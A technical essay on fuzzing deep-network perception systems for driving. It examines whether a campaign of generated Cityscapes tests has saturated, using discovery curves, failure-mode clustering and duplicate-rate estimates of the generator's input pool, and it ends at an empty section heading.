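# Judging when fuzzing of a deep perception system has saturated

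## How a perception system is fuzzed, and a study that asked whether fuzzing had saturated

A perception system is software that turns raw sensor readings, such as images from a car's front camera, into a description of the scene that the rest of the machine can act on. It is usually a deep neural network, a program that learns from examples what a car looks like instead of following hand-written rules. In driver-assistance systems, such networks detect objects, recognise lanes and perform semantic segmentation (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*). Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with a class from a fixed list, such as road, car, person or building.

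The obvious way to test such a network is to run it on photographs that people have already labelled and count the disagreements. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) published a widely used collection of such photographs in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They drove a camera car through 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided recording in heavy rain or snow. People labelled 5,000 of the images by hand, assigning each pixel a class, and the benchmark scores systems on 19 of the classes. Labelling and checking each image took more than an hour and a half on average. The labels for 3,475 images are public (2,975 for training and 500 for validation), and the organisers hold back the rest to rank submitted systems.

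A few thousand photographs are not many for a system that will meet millions of scenes, and labelling millions is impractical at an hour and a half each. Waiting for rare events on the road would also take too long, since a RAND Corporation study estimated that demonstrating an autonomous vehicle's reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. One way round the shortage is fuzzing, which means testing a system with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A generator is the program that produces the tests, together with its source data and the changes it may make. A campaign is one run of a generator against a system, with a given number of tests. Many generators start from an existing test and alter it, and each alteration is called a mutation.

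### The right answer for a picture nobody has labelled

Fuzzing was first developed for conventional software, where a crash is a sign that something went wrong. A segmentation network doesn't crash when it labels a truck as a building. It returns a well-formed but wrong answer, so the tester needs to know the right answer for a newly generated image. Software engineers call a source of right answers a test oracle.

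A driving simulator can label its images automatically because it placed every object in the scene. But a network may fail on simulated images because of the simulator itself, so developers then have to repeat the test in the real world. Developers can also alter real photographs in ways that keep the labels correct. Adding fog or sensor noise, or changing the brightness, doesn't change what the objects are, so the original labels still apply. These alterations are easy to make and find errors, but they never add new objects to the road.

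*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (Wang and Su, 2019) tests detectors by adding objects to photographs, without needing to label those objects. Its tool, MetaOD, pastes an extra object into a photograph, away from the objects already there, and runs the detector on both versions. Apart from the pasted object, the detections should match. If the detector finds a cyclist in the original but not after a car is added elsewhere in the street, it has made a mistake in at least one of the two pictures. Wang and Su collected 38,345 erroneous results across eight detectors from 292,206 input images. Because the method uses the detector's own output on the original as the standard, it doesn't catch objects missed in both versions or a failure to detect the pasted object.

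Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, closed that gap by changing the labels along with the picture. When the generator pastes a car from one labelled photograph into another, it uses the outline a human annotator drew in the first photograph to identify the pixels that now show the car. It labels those pixels "car" and leaves every other label as it was, so the new picture is fully labelled without further manual labelling.

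### How the generator makes a test

Woodlief and colleagues call the general approach semSensFuzz, and they built a version for a car with a single forward-facing camera. Its three mutations add a car, add a person, and change the colour of a car. Before a campaign, the generator goes through the labelled Cityscapes images once and makes an inventory of the cars and people in them.

To add an object, the generator picks a random image that contains a road. It then searches its inventory for objects of the right kind, excluding any that are partly hidden by something else or too small (under 100 pixels on the longer side for a vehicle, 50 for a person). It picks one of the remaining objects at random and runs three checks.

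The first check compares perspective. A program estimates the vanishing point of each of the two photographs, where parallel lines such as kerbs appear to meet, and both points must be in the same quarter of the frame. The second check is that the lower left corner of the object's bounding box is on road. The third is that the object's median brightness is within about 2 per cent of the median for the patch of street it will cover. If the object fails any check, the generator picks another and repeats the checks.

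An object that passes is placed in the new picture at the same pixel coordinates it had in the old one. This keeps its size and angle plausible, because the same kind of camera took all the photographs. Since the position is fixed, each combination of a street and a car can produce only one image.

Recolouring is simpler. The generator picks a car and shifts its hue. The windows mostly look the same afterwards, because a change of hue barely affects near-black pixels. White has no hue to shift, so for white cars the generator also darkens the bright pixels by a random amount and strengthens their colour. The labels stay the same because a car's colour does not affect its class.

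Each test is a fresh random draw from the same generator, regardless of how the perception system answered earlier tests, so a failure on one image does not make similar images more likely. Many fuzzers for neural networks use earlier results to guide later tests, but Woodlief and colleagues left this for future work. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) studied fuzzers that record which internal behaviours of a network each test triggers and use that record to choose the next tests. This guidance can narrow a campaign considerably. Under the selection strategy of the tool TensorFuzz, only 7 per cent of the available source images ever led to a failure, compared with 65 per cent under DeepHunter's strategy. Random selection avoids this narrowing, but most of the images it tests are ones the system handles easily.

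### What counts as a failing test

No segmentation network labels every pixel correctly, so "wrong" needs a threshold. Woodlief and colleagues ran each system on the original photograph and on the mutated one, scored both against their labels with the Cityscapes evaluation tool, and took the difference:

$$\text{drop} = \text{score}(\text{original}) - \text{score}(\text{mutated})$$

They describe the score as the percentage of correctly labelled pixels. A system that scores 85 per cent on the original image and 78 per cent on the mutated one has a drop of 7 percentage points. They attribute drops below 1 point to noise, mostly a few stray pixels along the edges of objects. A test with a larger drop is a failing test (they call it an "inconsistency"), and they sort failures into moderate (1 to 5 points), significant (5 to 10) and extreme (above 10). The hood of the camera car, visible at the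 bottom of every Cityscapes picture, fills about 4.3 per cent of the frame, so a significant failure is a mislabelled area larger than the hood.

Taking the difference between the two scores removes most of the effect of labelling errors, because the mutated image inherits its labels from the original and most of the errors appear in both scores. In a single score, these errors would be too large for a threshold of 1 point. When Cordts and colleagues had two people label the same 30 images, the two agreed on only 96 per cent of the pixels.

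The Cityscapes leaderboard uses another measure, and it is easy to confuse the two. It ranks systems by intersection over union, which for a given class is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the pixels that the system correctly gave to the class, FP those it gave to the class wrongly, and FN those it missed. The leaderboard figure is the average over classes. Woodlief and colleagues gloss this as "intuitively" the percentage of correctly labelled pixels, and the two can come far apart. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1 per cent of a picture and the network labels the whole figure as road. If the rest is right, 99 per cent of the pixels are correct, while the IoU for the class "person" is zero. Their comparison with the hood makes sense only for a share of pixels, so that is the natural way to take their drops.

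Taken that way, the definition lets a network pass even if it entirely misses a small added person or car, a consequence that Woodlief and colleagues do not discuss. A Cityscapes image has about two million pixels. The smallest person the generator will add measures 50 pixels on the longer side and so covers at most 2,500 pixels, or an eighth of one percent of the image. The smallest eligible car covers at most half of one percent. The threshold does catch errors over large areas, and in the paper's examples these errors affect large objects that were already in the image. In one, an added person stands in front of a bus and the system relabels the bus as a train, which lowers the score by 1.37 percentage points. In another, an added car hides part of a train and the system correctly identifies only part of what remains, which lowers the score by 5.25 points. In the most extreme example,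 a car added in front of a truck leads the system to label much of the truck as building, and the score falls by 23.3 points.

### The campaign and its failures

Woodlief and colleagues started with the 3,475 public Cityscapes images. They ran the best of their systems on all of them and discarded the 42 on which it scored under 95 per cent, reasoning that testing a mutation reveals little if the system already performs poorly on the original scene. The generator used the remaining 3,433 images to make 50,000 tests with each mutation, 150,000 in all, and every system ran on every test.

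The five systems were the highest-ranked on the Cityscapes leaderboard whose code and trained models anyone could download, with IoU scores between 83.3 and 85.4. They date from 2018 to 2021, and all specialize in this one labelling task. General-purpose models have since come within about ten points of them. One in *Open Vision Banana* (2026) scored 73.9 on the Cityscapes validation images without any Cityscapes training. The developers of the five specialist systems, by contrast, had very probably trained them on most of the photographs that the generator altered, since 2,975 of the 3,475 are Cityscapes training images. Failure rates on altered versions of photographs used in training may not carry over to new streets.

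Woodlief and colleagues counted 1,210 failures across the five systems, caused by 884 of the mutated images. Failures were rare. About one image in 170 made at least one system fail, and about one run in 620 ended in a failure. The systems also mostly failed on different images. At least 558 of the 884 images must have caused only one system to fail, because there were only 326 more failures than images.

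Adding a car caused 877 of the failures, adding a person 280, and recolouring a car 53. Recolouring a car changes about as many pixels as adding one, so the size of the altered region can't explain the difference between those two counts. Woodlief and colleagues take this as support for mutations that change the content of the scene. The difference between cars and people is harder to interpret. People are smaller and hide less of what is behind them, and missing a person completely often produces an error below the failure threshold. The lower count for people may therefore reflect how failures were measured as much as how the networks performed.

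EfficientPS had 477 failures, over three times as many as the system with the fewest, and NVIDIA SemSeg had 211. The other three systems each had more than 100. Every system had at least one significant failure, and there were 20 extreme failures across three systems. Woodlief and colleagues had not expected the two systems with the best leaderboard scores to fail most often, and they suggest that the strongest systems may be more brittle under certain conditions. That may be right, but the strongest systems may also fail more often because they have more accuracy to lose. A system that already mislabels a truck in the original photograph can't lose accuracy on that truck when a car is pasted in.

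### Failures that do not count

Some tests fail because the generator produced an unrealistic image, such as one where the pasted car is half the size it should be or gleams with sunlight on an overcast day. No camera could have taken such a picture, so the failure does not reveal a weakness that matters on the road. These failures are called false positives, and the count of 1,210 includes them.

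To find out how common false positives were, the three researchers looked at every failing test with a drop of 5 points or more and a tenth of those with a drop between 1 and 5. They counted an image as a false positive if any one of them thought it unrealistic, a strict rule that raises the rates. The table gives the rates that Woodlief and colleagues reported, along with each system's leaderboard score and its average time to process one image with an added car. A dash means no rate exists for that band.

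| System | Leaderboard score (IoU) | False positives, drop of 1–5 points | False positives, 5–10 points | False positives, 10 points or more | Seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA SemSeg | 85.4 | 11% | 67% | 50% | 3.42 |
| EfficientPS | 84.2 | 43% | 47% | 53% | 0.84 |
| DecoupleSegNet | 83.7 | 38% | 75% | — | 1.43 |
| SDCNet | 83.5 | 42% | 0% | 0% | 1.33 |
| HRNetV2+OCR | 83.3 | 28% | 67% | — | 0.60 |

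These rates are high, and for four of the five systems they are higher among the significant failures than among the moderate ones, presumably because a badly flawed image is more likely to produce a large error. The extreme column covers only 20 failures across three systems, so the zero for SDCNet means little.

These flaws arise partly because the generator's checks are coarse. Two vanishing points can fall in the same quarter of the frame and still be far enough apart that a pasted car looks like a toy. The position check tests one corner of the bounding box, and in one picture the generator placed a car on top of a person walking a dog. The brightness check compares medians, so a car with a hard, sunny reflection can pass on a cloudy street. The generator does not handle shadows. Recolouring also turned one car's brake lights blue along with the paint and left blocky distortions on cars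 with strong glare.

Woodlief and colleagues tried to filter out unrealistic images automatically by training a second network on more than 48,000 original and generated images. The network learned to tell generated images from originals, but it could not separate realistic generated images from unrealistic ones. To teach it that distinction, they would have had to sort about 24,000 generated images by hand, which they judged too much work. They still consider the false-positive rate tolerable, because a person can dismiss a bad image in a few seconds and only a few hundred of 150,000 tests need review.

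### What the campaign cost

Making a test took 593 milliseconds on average for an added car, 642 for an added person and 105 for a change of colour, so generating all 150,000 takes about 19 hours. Running the tests takes longer, and the time depends heavily on the system. HRNetV2+OCR took about as long to process an image as the generator took to make one, and NVIDIA SemSeg took more than five times as long. Running all five systems one after another on the same hardware would take about 13 days. Labelling 150,000 images by hand, at an hour and a half each, would take one person more than 100 working years. The images are also reusable, so a developer with a new version of a network only has to run it on them.

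The group has continued this work. In 2023 it applied the same idea to LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, and generated over 50,000 tests for five perception systems with a low rate of false positives. Woodlief's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data*, covers both test generation from real data and methods for formally stating a vehicle's safety requirements and monitoring them while it drives.

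### Two findings about saturation

A generator like this one can keep pasting cars into streets indefinitely, and the researchers stopped at a round number of their choosing, 150,000. They therefore looked for signs of saturation, the state in which further tests from the same generator yield almost nothing new. They reported two, both about the campaign as a whole.

One was a discovery curve, a plot of the number of items found so far against the number of tests run. Woodlief and colleagues drew one for each system and counted only the significant and extreme failures, those with a drop of 5 points or more. They averaged each curve over 10 permutations to control for the randomness in the generator's choices. They write that the number of failures "continues to increase even at 150,000 tests, indicating that fuzzing has not saturated".

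For the other, they counted duplicates, meaning tests identical to an earlier one in the same campaign. A generator that picks streets and cars at random will sometimes pick the same combination twice. This happened in 1,228 of the 150,000 tests, or 0.82 per cent, "suggesting that fuzzing was not near saturation".

A developer deciding whether to run another 150,000 tests wants to know whether the system still has kinds of error that no test has revealed. Can the developer tell this from a count of repeated images or a curve of failing tests?

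## What can run out: inputs, failing inputs or failure modes

The duplicate rate measures repetition among images and the discovery curve counts failing tests, but neither counts kinds of error. Calling a campaign saturated means little without specifying whether it has run out of new inputs, new failing inputs or new failure modes.

There are at least four candidates. Let $X$ be the set of distinct inputs that the generator can make, and let $F$ be the failing inputs among them. Behind the failing inputs lie failure modes, groups of failing tests that a tester judges to share one cause or one kind of error. Write $g$ for the rule that assigns each failing input to a failure mode, and $M$ for the set of modes it produces. The fourth candidate is $W$, the set of situations that the real world can present to the camera. The sets $X$, $F$ and $M$ are related in a simple way:

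$$F \subseteq X, \qquad M = g(F), \qquad |M| \le |F| \le |X|$$

A fuzzing campaign finds its last new failure mode no later than its last new failing input, and its last new failing input no later than its last new input. If the system always gives the same answer to the same image, a generator that has run out of new inputs can't reveal any more failing inputs or failure modes. But it may have revealed its last failure mode long before it runs out of new inputs. This ordering doesn't include $W$, because $W$ contains situations the generator can't make and lacks some of the images it does make.

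### How the counts come apart

A network might label a truck as a building whenever a car hides the truck's cab. A generator with one photograph of such a truck and 1,000 different cars that fit in front of the cab could make 1,000 different images. Every image would be a failing test, so the discovery curve would keep rising, but the developer would learn nothing new after the first failure. The most extreme failure that Woodlief and colleagues showed has this form, and their curve counts each such image separately.

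Failing inputs can also run out before inputs do. Suppose the network makes errors only when a car is placed close to an odd-looking street sweeper in one of the 3,433 photographs, and only 40 cars can be placed close enough. Once the generator has produced those 40 combinations, it can keep making new images of the other streets for weeks without another failure.

In practice, a test campaign can produce many failing tests but few new failures. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that steers a simulated car from camera images, with 50 tests per run. One search method, which started from failures already on record, produced an average of 36.8 failing tests per run, but 33.0 of these were exact replays of recorded failures. The other 3.8 were new inputs that covered only about 1.1 kinds of behaviour.

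A search can find more failures but fewer kinds of failure. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of searching for failures in driving software. In an emergency-braking scenario, a search that used a statistical model to skip some simulations found 164 failures per run but reached only 11 per cent of the failure groups. A search that simulated every test in detail found 76 failures per run and reached 60 per cent of the groups.

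### What the generator cannot make

A generator that has revealed every failure mode it can may still have missed others. The 2022 generator can't test whether the network recognises an overturned car unless one of the Cityscapes photographs shows an overturned car that it can paste. It also can't test the network on a street in heavy snow, because the photographs show no such streets and none of the mutations adds heavy snow.

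The realism checks narrow the range further. The brightness check rules out a sunlit car against a shaded wall, although drivers see that every day. Stricter checks would reduce false positives but also exclude more pictures that a camera could take. Looser checks let in images from outside $W$, which can form their own failure modes. A group of failures that all involve half-size cars is a weakness of the generator, so a tester should remove false positives before counting modes.

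A simulator can impose the same kind of limit. Sorokin and colleagues ran some searches in a simple simulator that simplifies the physics and gives the driving software the true positions of obstacles, so no obstacle-detection error can occur. In a scenario where another car cuts in, six runs of about 612 tests each found no failure that also occurred in a detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator found 129 failures per run in about 320 tests. A discovery curve of confirmed failures from the simple simulator would have been flat from the first test, and a tester who took flatness for saturation would have stopped without finding a confirmed failure.

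Tests miss some situations because nobody thought to include them. Proma and Alexander (2023) give the example of a courier robot that meets two people carrying a pane of glass. The robot detects both people, mistakes the glass for a gap between them and drives into it. Tests based on the robot's own components may never cover this case, because no component may have been designed for it. They favour measuring tests against a list of outside circumstances, an approach called situation coverage, though they say it needs more empirical research. Nobody has a complete list of such circumstances, so a tester can't observe that $W$ has been exhausted. Saturation is always judged relative to a generator, and whether to change the generator is a separate decision.

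### Why a neural network's failures are hard to tell apart

The last of the four, failure modes, is what the developer asked about and the hardest to count. Ordinary software crashes at a particular line, and a tester can record which branches of the code each test ran. The tester can count these crash sites and branches, though they are imperfect markers because one bug can crash a program in several places. Eventually a programmer finds the faulty statement, and two failures that disappear with the same correction had the same cause. A neural network has no faulty statement to correct, so its developers retrain it, which changes a great many of its internal values at once.

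Researchers have tried to find a substitute for code branches inside the network, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) checked whether sets of images with higher coverage also revealed more failure modes, as they counted them. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they drew 60 random samples at each of five sizes. The correlations lay between −0.22 and 0.22, and none was statistically significant. A few coverage measures did better at some sample sizes, but not reliably.

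Testers have therefore turned to grouping failures by what the image looks like, what wrong answer the network gave, how the vehicle behaved afterwards, or what the scene contained.

### Grouping by image features

To count failure modes, Aghababaeyan and colleagues cluster the images that a network classifies wrongly. They call each cluster a fault and treat it as one cause of error. The procedure has six steps:

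1. Collect every misclassified image, from the training set as well as the test set.
2. Run these images through VGG-16, a separate network already trained to recognise objects, and record 512 of its internal values for each image. These values reflect things like shapes and colours.
3. Add two more values, the image's true class and the class that the tested network gave it.
4. Compress the 514 values into fewer with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar images close together. With 514 dimensions the images lie too sparsely for most clustering algorithms to find boundaries.
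5. Run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for crowded regions. Each crowded region becomes a cluster, and the images in between count as noise.
6. Try different settings and keep those that give the tightest and best-separated clusters, then inspect the clusters for shared patterns.

The table gives the results for the six combinations of network and image collection that Aghababaeyan and colleagues studied.

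| Images | Network | Misclassified images | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | LeNet-5 | 9,270 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 11,296 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | LeNet-4 | 6,793 | 141 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | LeNet-5 | 3,160 | 147 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | ResNet20 | 3,575 | 177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer ConvNet | 2,880 | 187 |

The network with the fewest misclassified images has the most clusters. If the clusters reflect real failure modes, the number of failures is a poor guide to the number of failure modes.

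This grouping has more direct validation than the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues reasoned that if the images in a cluster fail for the same reason, training the network on some of them should fix the rest. They retrained each of the two CIFAR-10 networks on its original training data plus 85 per cent of one cluster, then tested it on the remaining 15 per cent. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each network, five times per cluster. The original networks had misclassified all of these images. After retraining, the two networks correctly classified an average of 67 and 69 per cent of the held-out images, compared with 28 and 30 per cent of the images in other clusters.

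This is good evidence that the images in a large cluster have something in common, but much weaker evidence that two clusters are two failure modes. The figure for "other clusters" is an average over as many as 186 clusters, so if retraining on one cluster had repaired its nearest neighbour just as well, the average would have risen by only about 0.2 percentage points. The experiment also wouldn't reveal a cluster that combines two causes, because a random 85 per cent of its images would include examples of both. Merging similar clusters in pairs or cutting each one in half would probably have produced much the same results. The experiment therefore supports grouping by features but doesn't show how fine the groups should be.

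Discarding images that fit no cluster as noise creates a more specific problem for judging saturation. Aghababaeyan and colleagues discarded between 56 and 213 such test images per network and treated the number of clusters as a minimum. This is reasonable for comparing sets of tests, but a failure mode that has appeared only once will usually look like noise, and a tester needs to see those first appearances to know that a campaign is still finding new things. Sorokin and colleagues used the same clustering algorithm and, based on preliminary experiments, required at least three failures per cluster for one driving system and six for another. With these settings, a campaign could keep finding isolated new kinds of failure while its count of failure modes stayed the same.

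Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) reused the method in *CAFD* to count failure modes when evaluating a tool that picks out the unlabelled images most worth labelling. They kept the original settings and found 319 failure modes for a CIFAR-10 network, 690 for a network with 100 classes and 5,801 for one with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Because they had grouped all the failures beforehand, they could calculate what share of the modes any selection of images would reveal. The tool's top 12 per cent of the test images contained 97 per cent of the modes for CIFAR-10 but only 56 per cent for ImageNet. This share can't be calculated during a fuzzing campaign, because the total number of modes is unknown.

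The method would need some adaptation for street scenes. All these networks give one answer per image, while a segmentation network may get only one region of an image wrong. Features of the whole image would mostly describe the street, so two images of the same street could land in one cluster even if the network mislabelled a bus in one and a wall in the other. Clustering only the mislabelled region and its surroundings would probably work better. Other features and algorithms are also possible. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) uses features from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, and a simpler algorithm, k-means.

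### Grouping by the wrong answer

A much simpler rule is to group failures in which the network gave the same wrong answer. Duan, Che and Yang (2026), in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes*, measure the diversity of failures by counting the distinct wrong classes among them. Their tool starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and alters the regions that matter most to the network's decision. It uses the results so far to choose the next change, and it aims at each wrong class in turn. An image in a ten-class collection has only nine possible wrong answers. The tool reached 8 or 9 of them on CIFAR-10 and 5 or 6 on handwritten digits, while recording thousands of failures.

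The rule needs no settings and anyone can reproduce it. Duan and colleagues justify it by its use in earlier studies. That is a fair reason to use it for comparing tools, but it doesn't establish that failures with the same wrong class have the same cause. A network might label one truck as a building because a car hides its wheels, and another because its plain grey side looks like a wall. Training on more pictures of partly hidden trucks might fix the first error but not the second.

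### Grouping by behaviour

If the system under test drives a vehicle, a tester can compare what the vehicle did. For the simulated car, Xu and colleagues recorded its distance from the centre of the road at every time step of a failed drive. They padded the shorter recordings with zeros to make them all the same length and sorted them with k-means, which divides the recordings into $k$ groups of similar ones. The tester chooses $k$. If $E$ is the set of new failures in a run and $g_k$ is the grouping into $k$ groups, the run's score is the number of groups it reached:

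$$N_k(E) = |\{g_k(e) : e \in E\}|$$

Counting the k-means groups that failures reach works for comparing search methods, because one method's failures may reach 12 of 20 groups and another's only 5. But it can't show whether a single campaign has saturated. Given enough distinct failures, k-means divides them into as many groups as the tester asked for, so the total gives no information about the system.

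The traces also reflect perception only indirectly. Two different labelling errors can send a car off the road along the same path, and a segmentation network tested on still photographs, as in the 2022 study, produces no path. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their clusters "remain proxies for distinct faults and root causes".

### Grouping by what is in the scene

A scene graph describes a picture as a set of objects and the relations between them, such as a car in the left lane and ahead of the camera. *S3C* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) used such graphs to sort a driving system's inputs into classes. Two images with very different pixels belong to the same class if they show the same kinds of objects in the same relations.

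The validation compares the classes with actual failures. In simulation, S3C was better than existing techniques at telling apart the classes of inputs that cause failures. On public driving datasets, it showed both potential and shortcomings. A simulator has the position of every object, whereas for a photograph other software has to infer the graph and can make mistakes.

Scene graphs help in judging saturation because their classes apply to passing tests and recordings of real driving as well as to failing tests. A tester can therefore list the kinds of scene that occur on the road but not in the campaign, which partly shows what the generator leaves out. Scene classes are a less direct count of failure modes, since one scene type can produce several kinds of error and one weakness can show up in many scene types.

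### When the grouping decides the verdict

Two of the 2026 studies show how much the number of failures depends on the rule for counting them. Both tested a ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10. Duan and colleagues reached nearly all of the nine wrong classes available, so by that rule there was almost nothing left to find. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues counted 319 failure modes, far more than the nine that the first rule allows however long a campaign runs. The comparison isn't exact, because the two teams trained their networks separately and only one team altered its images.

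The running case allows a rough calculation. EfficientPS had 477 failures in the 2022 campaign. Suppose each of them fell at random into one of $G$ equally likely groups. The expected number of groups found, and the chance that the next failure would open a new one, are

$$G\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)^{477}\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(1-\frac{1}{G}\right)^{477}$$

One rule might group failures by the class that the network wrongly gave to the largest area, which allows 19 groups. Another might use the pair of true class and wrong class, such as bus and train, which allows 19 × 18 = 342. A third might use yes-or-no features of the scene, such as whether there is a bus, whether the added car is left of it, and whether the street is in shade. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) explains that $n$ independent features give $2^n$ classes of scene. Three features therefore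 give 8 classes, and 18 features give 262,144.

| Grouping rule | Possible groups | Expected groups found | Chance that the next failure is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 19 | 19 | practically zero |
| Pair of true and wrong class | 342 | 257 | 25% |
| 18 yes-or-no scene features | 262,144 | 477 | 99.8% |

Whether the campaign has saturated depends on how the same 477 failures are grouped. By wrong class it finished long ago, by class pair it has some way to go, and by scene features it has barely started. It could not have finished by scene features, since there are more groups than the 150,000 tests. The true figures would differ, because real failures cluster in common groups instead of spreading evenly and some combinations of features can't occur, but the pattern would remain. At the extremes, a rule that puts every error into a single group saturates at the first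 failure, and a rule that gives every image its own group is the same as counting failing inputs.

The level of detail has also changed a conclusion in practice. In the simulated-car experiments of Xu and colleagues, several other methods reached more kinds of failure than DreamTest when $k$ was small, but DreamTest reached more than they did when $k$ was larger.

Failure modes can still be worth counting despite this arbitrariness if the tester fixes the grouping rule before the campaign and reports results at several levels of detail. Fixing the rule early prevents anyone from choosing it to suit the result, and reporting several levels shows whether the verdict depends on the level chosen. Xu and colleagues reported results for every value of $k$ from 2 to 40, with the same groups for all methods, arguing that a single value can bias the comparison. The level of detail can also be varied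 with scene graphs. Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, in *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties*, describe a tool for a driving simulator that lets the user adjust the graphs' precision.

Fixing a rule in advance is easy for wrong classes or scene features but harder for clusters, because the clustering algorithm sets boundaries based on the failures it receives. New failures can fill the gap between two clusters and merge them, so the count of failure modes may fall as a campaign goes on. A tester can avoid this by clustering the failures from a pilot campaign, freezing the groups, and deciding beforehand how far a later failure must lie from all of them to count as new. An isolated failure would then start a new group instead of being discarded as noise.

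The choice of grouping matters little if the levels agree, but if they disagree, as in the table, the developer has to decide which level matters. The most sensible guide is to treat two groups as one failure mode, for practical purposes, if the same retraining fixes both. Aghababaeyan and colleagues came close to measuring this when they tested each retrained network on all the other clusters, but they reported only the averages. The separate results for each pair of clusters would show which ones to merge. Collecting them for every cluster would be difficult. The retraining experiment covered only the ten largest clusters for each network because some of the others were too small. The amount of computation required had also limited it to two small networks, and a street-scene network takes far longer to train.

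## Duplicate inputs and what their rate measures

The generator that Woodlief and colleagues built repeated itself 1,228 times in 150,000 tests. That count is enough to estimate how many different images the generator can make, for the same reason that people in a small group often share a birthday. In a room of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is slightly better than even, because 23 people form 253 pairs and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

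### From repeats to the size of the pool

Suppose a generator can make $N$ different inputs, all equally likely, and picks one at random for each test. After $k$ tests with few repeats it has used about $k$ of the $N$ inputs, so the next test repeats an earlier one with a chance of about $k/N$. Adding up these chances over a campaign of $n$ tests gives the expected number of duplicates, $D$:

$$D \approx \frac{0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + (n-1)}{N} \approx \frac{n^2}{2N}$$

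The approximation works while $n$ is small beside $N$. Turned around, it gives the size of the pool:

$$N \approx \frac{n^2}{2D} = \frac{150{,}000^2}{2 \times 1{,}228} \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

Chance variation has little effect on this estimate. A count of rare coincidences typically varies by about its square root, which is 35 for a count of 1,228. A change of twice that size would move the estimate only to 8.7 or 9.7 million.

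On this estimate, the campaign's 148,772 different images were about 1.6 per cent of the pool, so the next test would have about that chance of repeating an earlier one. This is twice the reported rate of 0.82 per cent, which is an average over the whole campaign, including the early tests, which had almost nothing to repeat. A developer deciding whether to continue needs the current chance, $2D/n$, rather than the average, $D/n$.

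Duplicates grow with the square of the number of tests, so a duplicate rate means little without that number. A campaign of only 10,000 tests with the same 0.82 per cent rate would suggest a pool of about 610,000 inputs. The table shows the duplicates expected from one pool of 9.2 million equally likely inputs in campaigns of different lengths. The approximation no longer holds for the longer campaigns, so the figures come from the exact expected number of different inputs, $N[1-(1-1/N)^n]$.

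| Tests run | Duplicates so far, as a share of all tests | Chance that the next test is a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 150,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 million | 5% | 10% |
| 10 million | 39% | 66% |
| 50 million | 82% | 99.6% |

### Three mutations, three pools

The 2022 campaign didn't draw from a single pool. It made 50,000 tests with each of three mutations, and a picture with a recoloured car will not match one with an added pedestrian. Duplicates therefore arise within each mutation separately:

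$$D \approx \frac{50{,}000^2}{2N_1} + \frac{50{,}000^2}{2N_2} + \frac{50{,}000^2}{2N_3}$$

Woodlief and colleagues gave only the total of 9.2 million images, which is consistent with many different pool sizes. If the three pools were the same size, each would hold about 3.1 million images. For the mutations that add an object, that would mean an average of about 890 usable objects for each of the 3,433 streets, which seems reasonable.

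At the other extreme, all 1,228 duplicates could have come from one mutation. That mutation's pool would then hold only about 1 million images. The campaign would have used nearly 5 per cent of them, and the next test with that mutation would have about a 5 per cent chance of being a repeat.

The extreme case is unlikely, though, because it would leave at least one of the two object-adding mutations with no duplicates in 50,000 tests, which would be surprising for any pool smaller than about 400 million. A pool that large would need about 120,000 usable objects per street, or about 35 unobstructed cars or people from every photograph in the collection, all fitting the same street. The truth is probably in between, and three separate counts would have shown where with no extra work.

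### Why unequal chances make the estimate too low

The calculation also assumed that all inputs are equally likely, which is false for this generator because it picks a street before it looks for an object that fits. If 100 cars fit one street and 1,900 fit another, each picture of the first street is 19 times as likely as each picture of the second.

Let $p_i$ be the chance of input $i$. Two random tests match with a chance equal to the sum of the squares $p_i^2$, and this sum is smallest when all the chances are equal:

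$$\sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{N} = \sum_i \left(p_i - \frac{1}{N}\right)^2 \ge 0$$

Unequal chances therefore produce more duplicates than equal ones would, so a tester who assumes equal chances will underestimate the pool's size. Apart from sampling error, $n^2/(2D)$ is a lower bound on $N$.

The gap can be large. Suppose that half of the 3,433 streets accept 100 cars each and the other half accept 1,900. The pool then holds 3.4 million pictures, but the estimate from duplicates in 50,000 tests would be roughly two-thirds of a million, because most of the repeats would come from the streets that accept few cars. The 9.2 million for the 2022 generator is therefore best read as at least about 9 million, and the share of the pool used as at most about 1.6 per cent.

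The estimate $2D/n$ for the chance that the next test is a repeat is more robust. It stays close even when some inputs are more likely than others, as long as hardly any input has turned up three or more times. A tester can check this condition from the list of tests.

### The same idea applied to image generators

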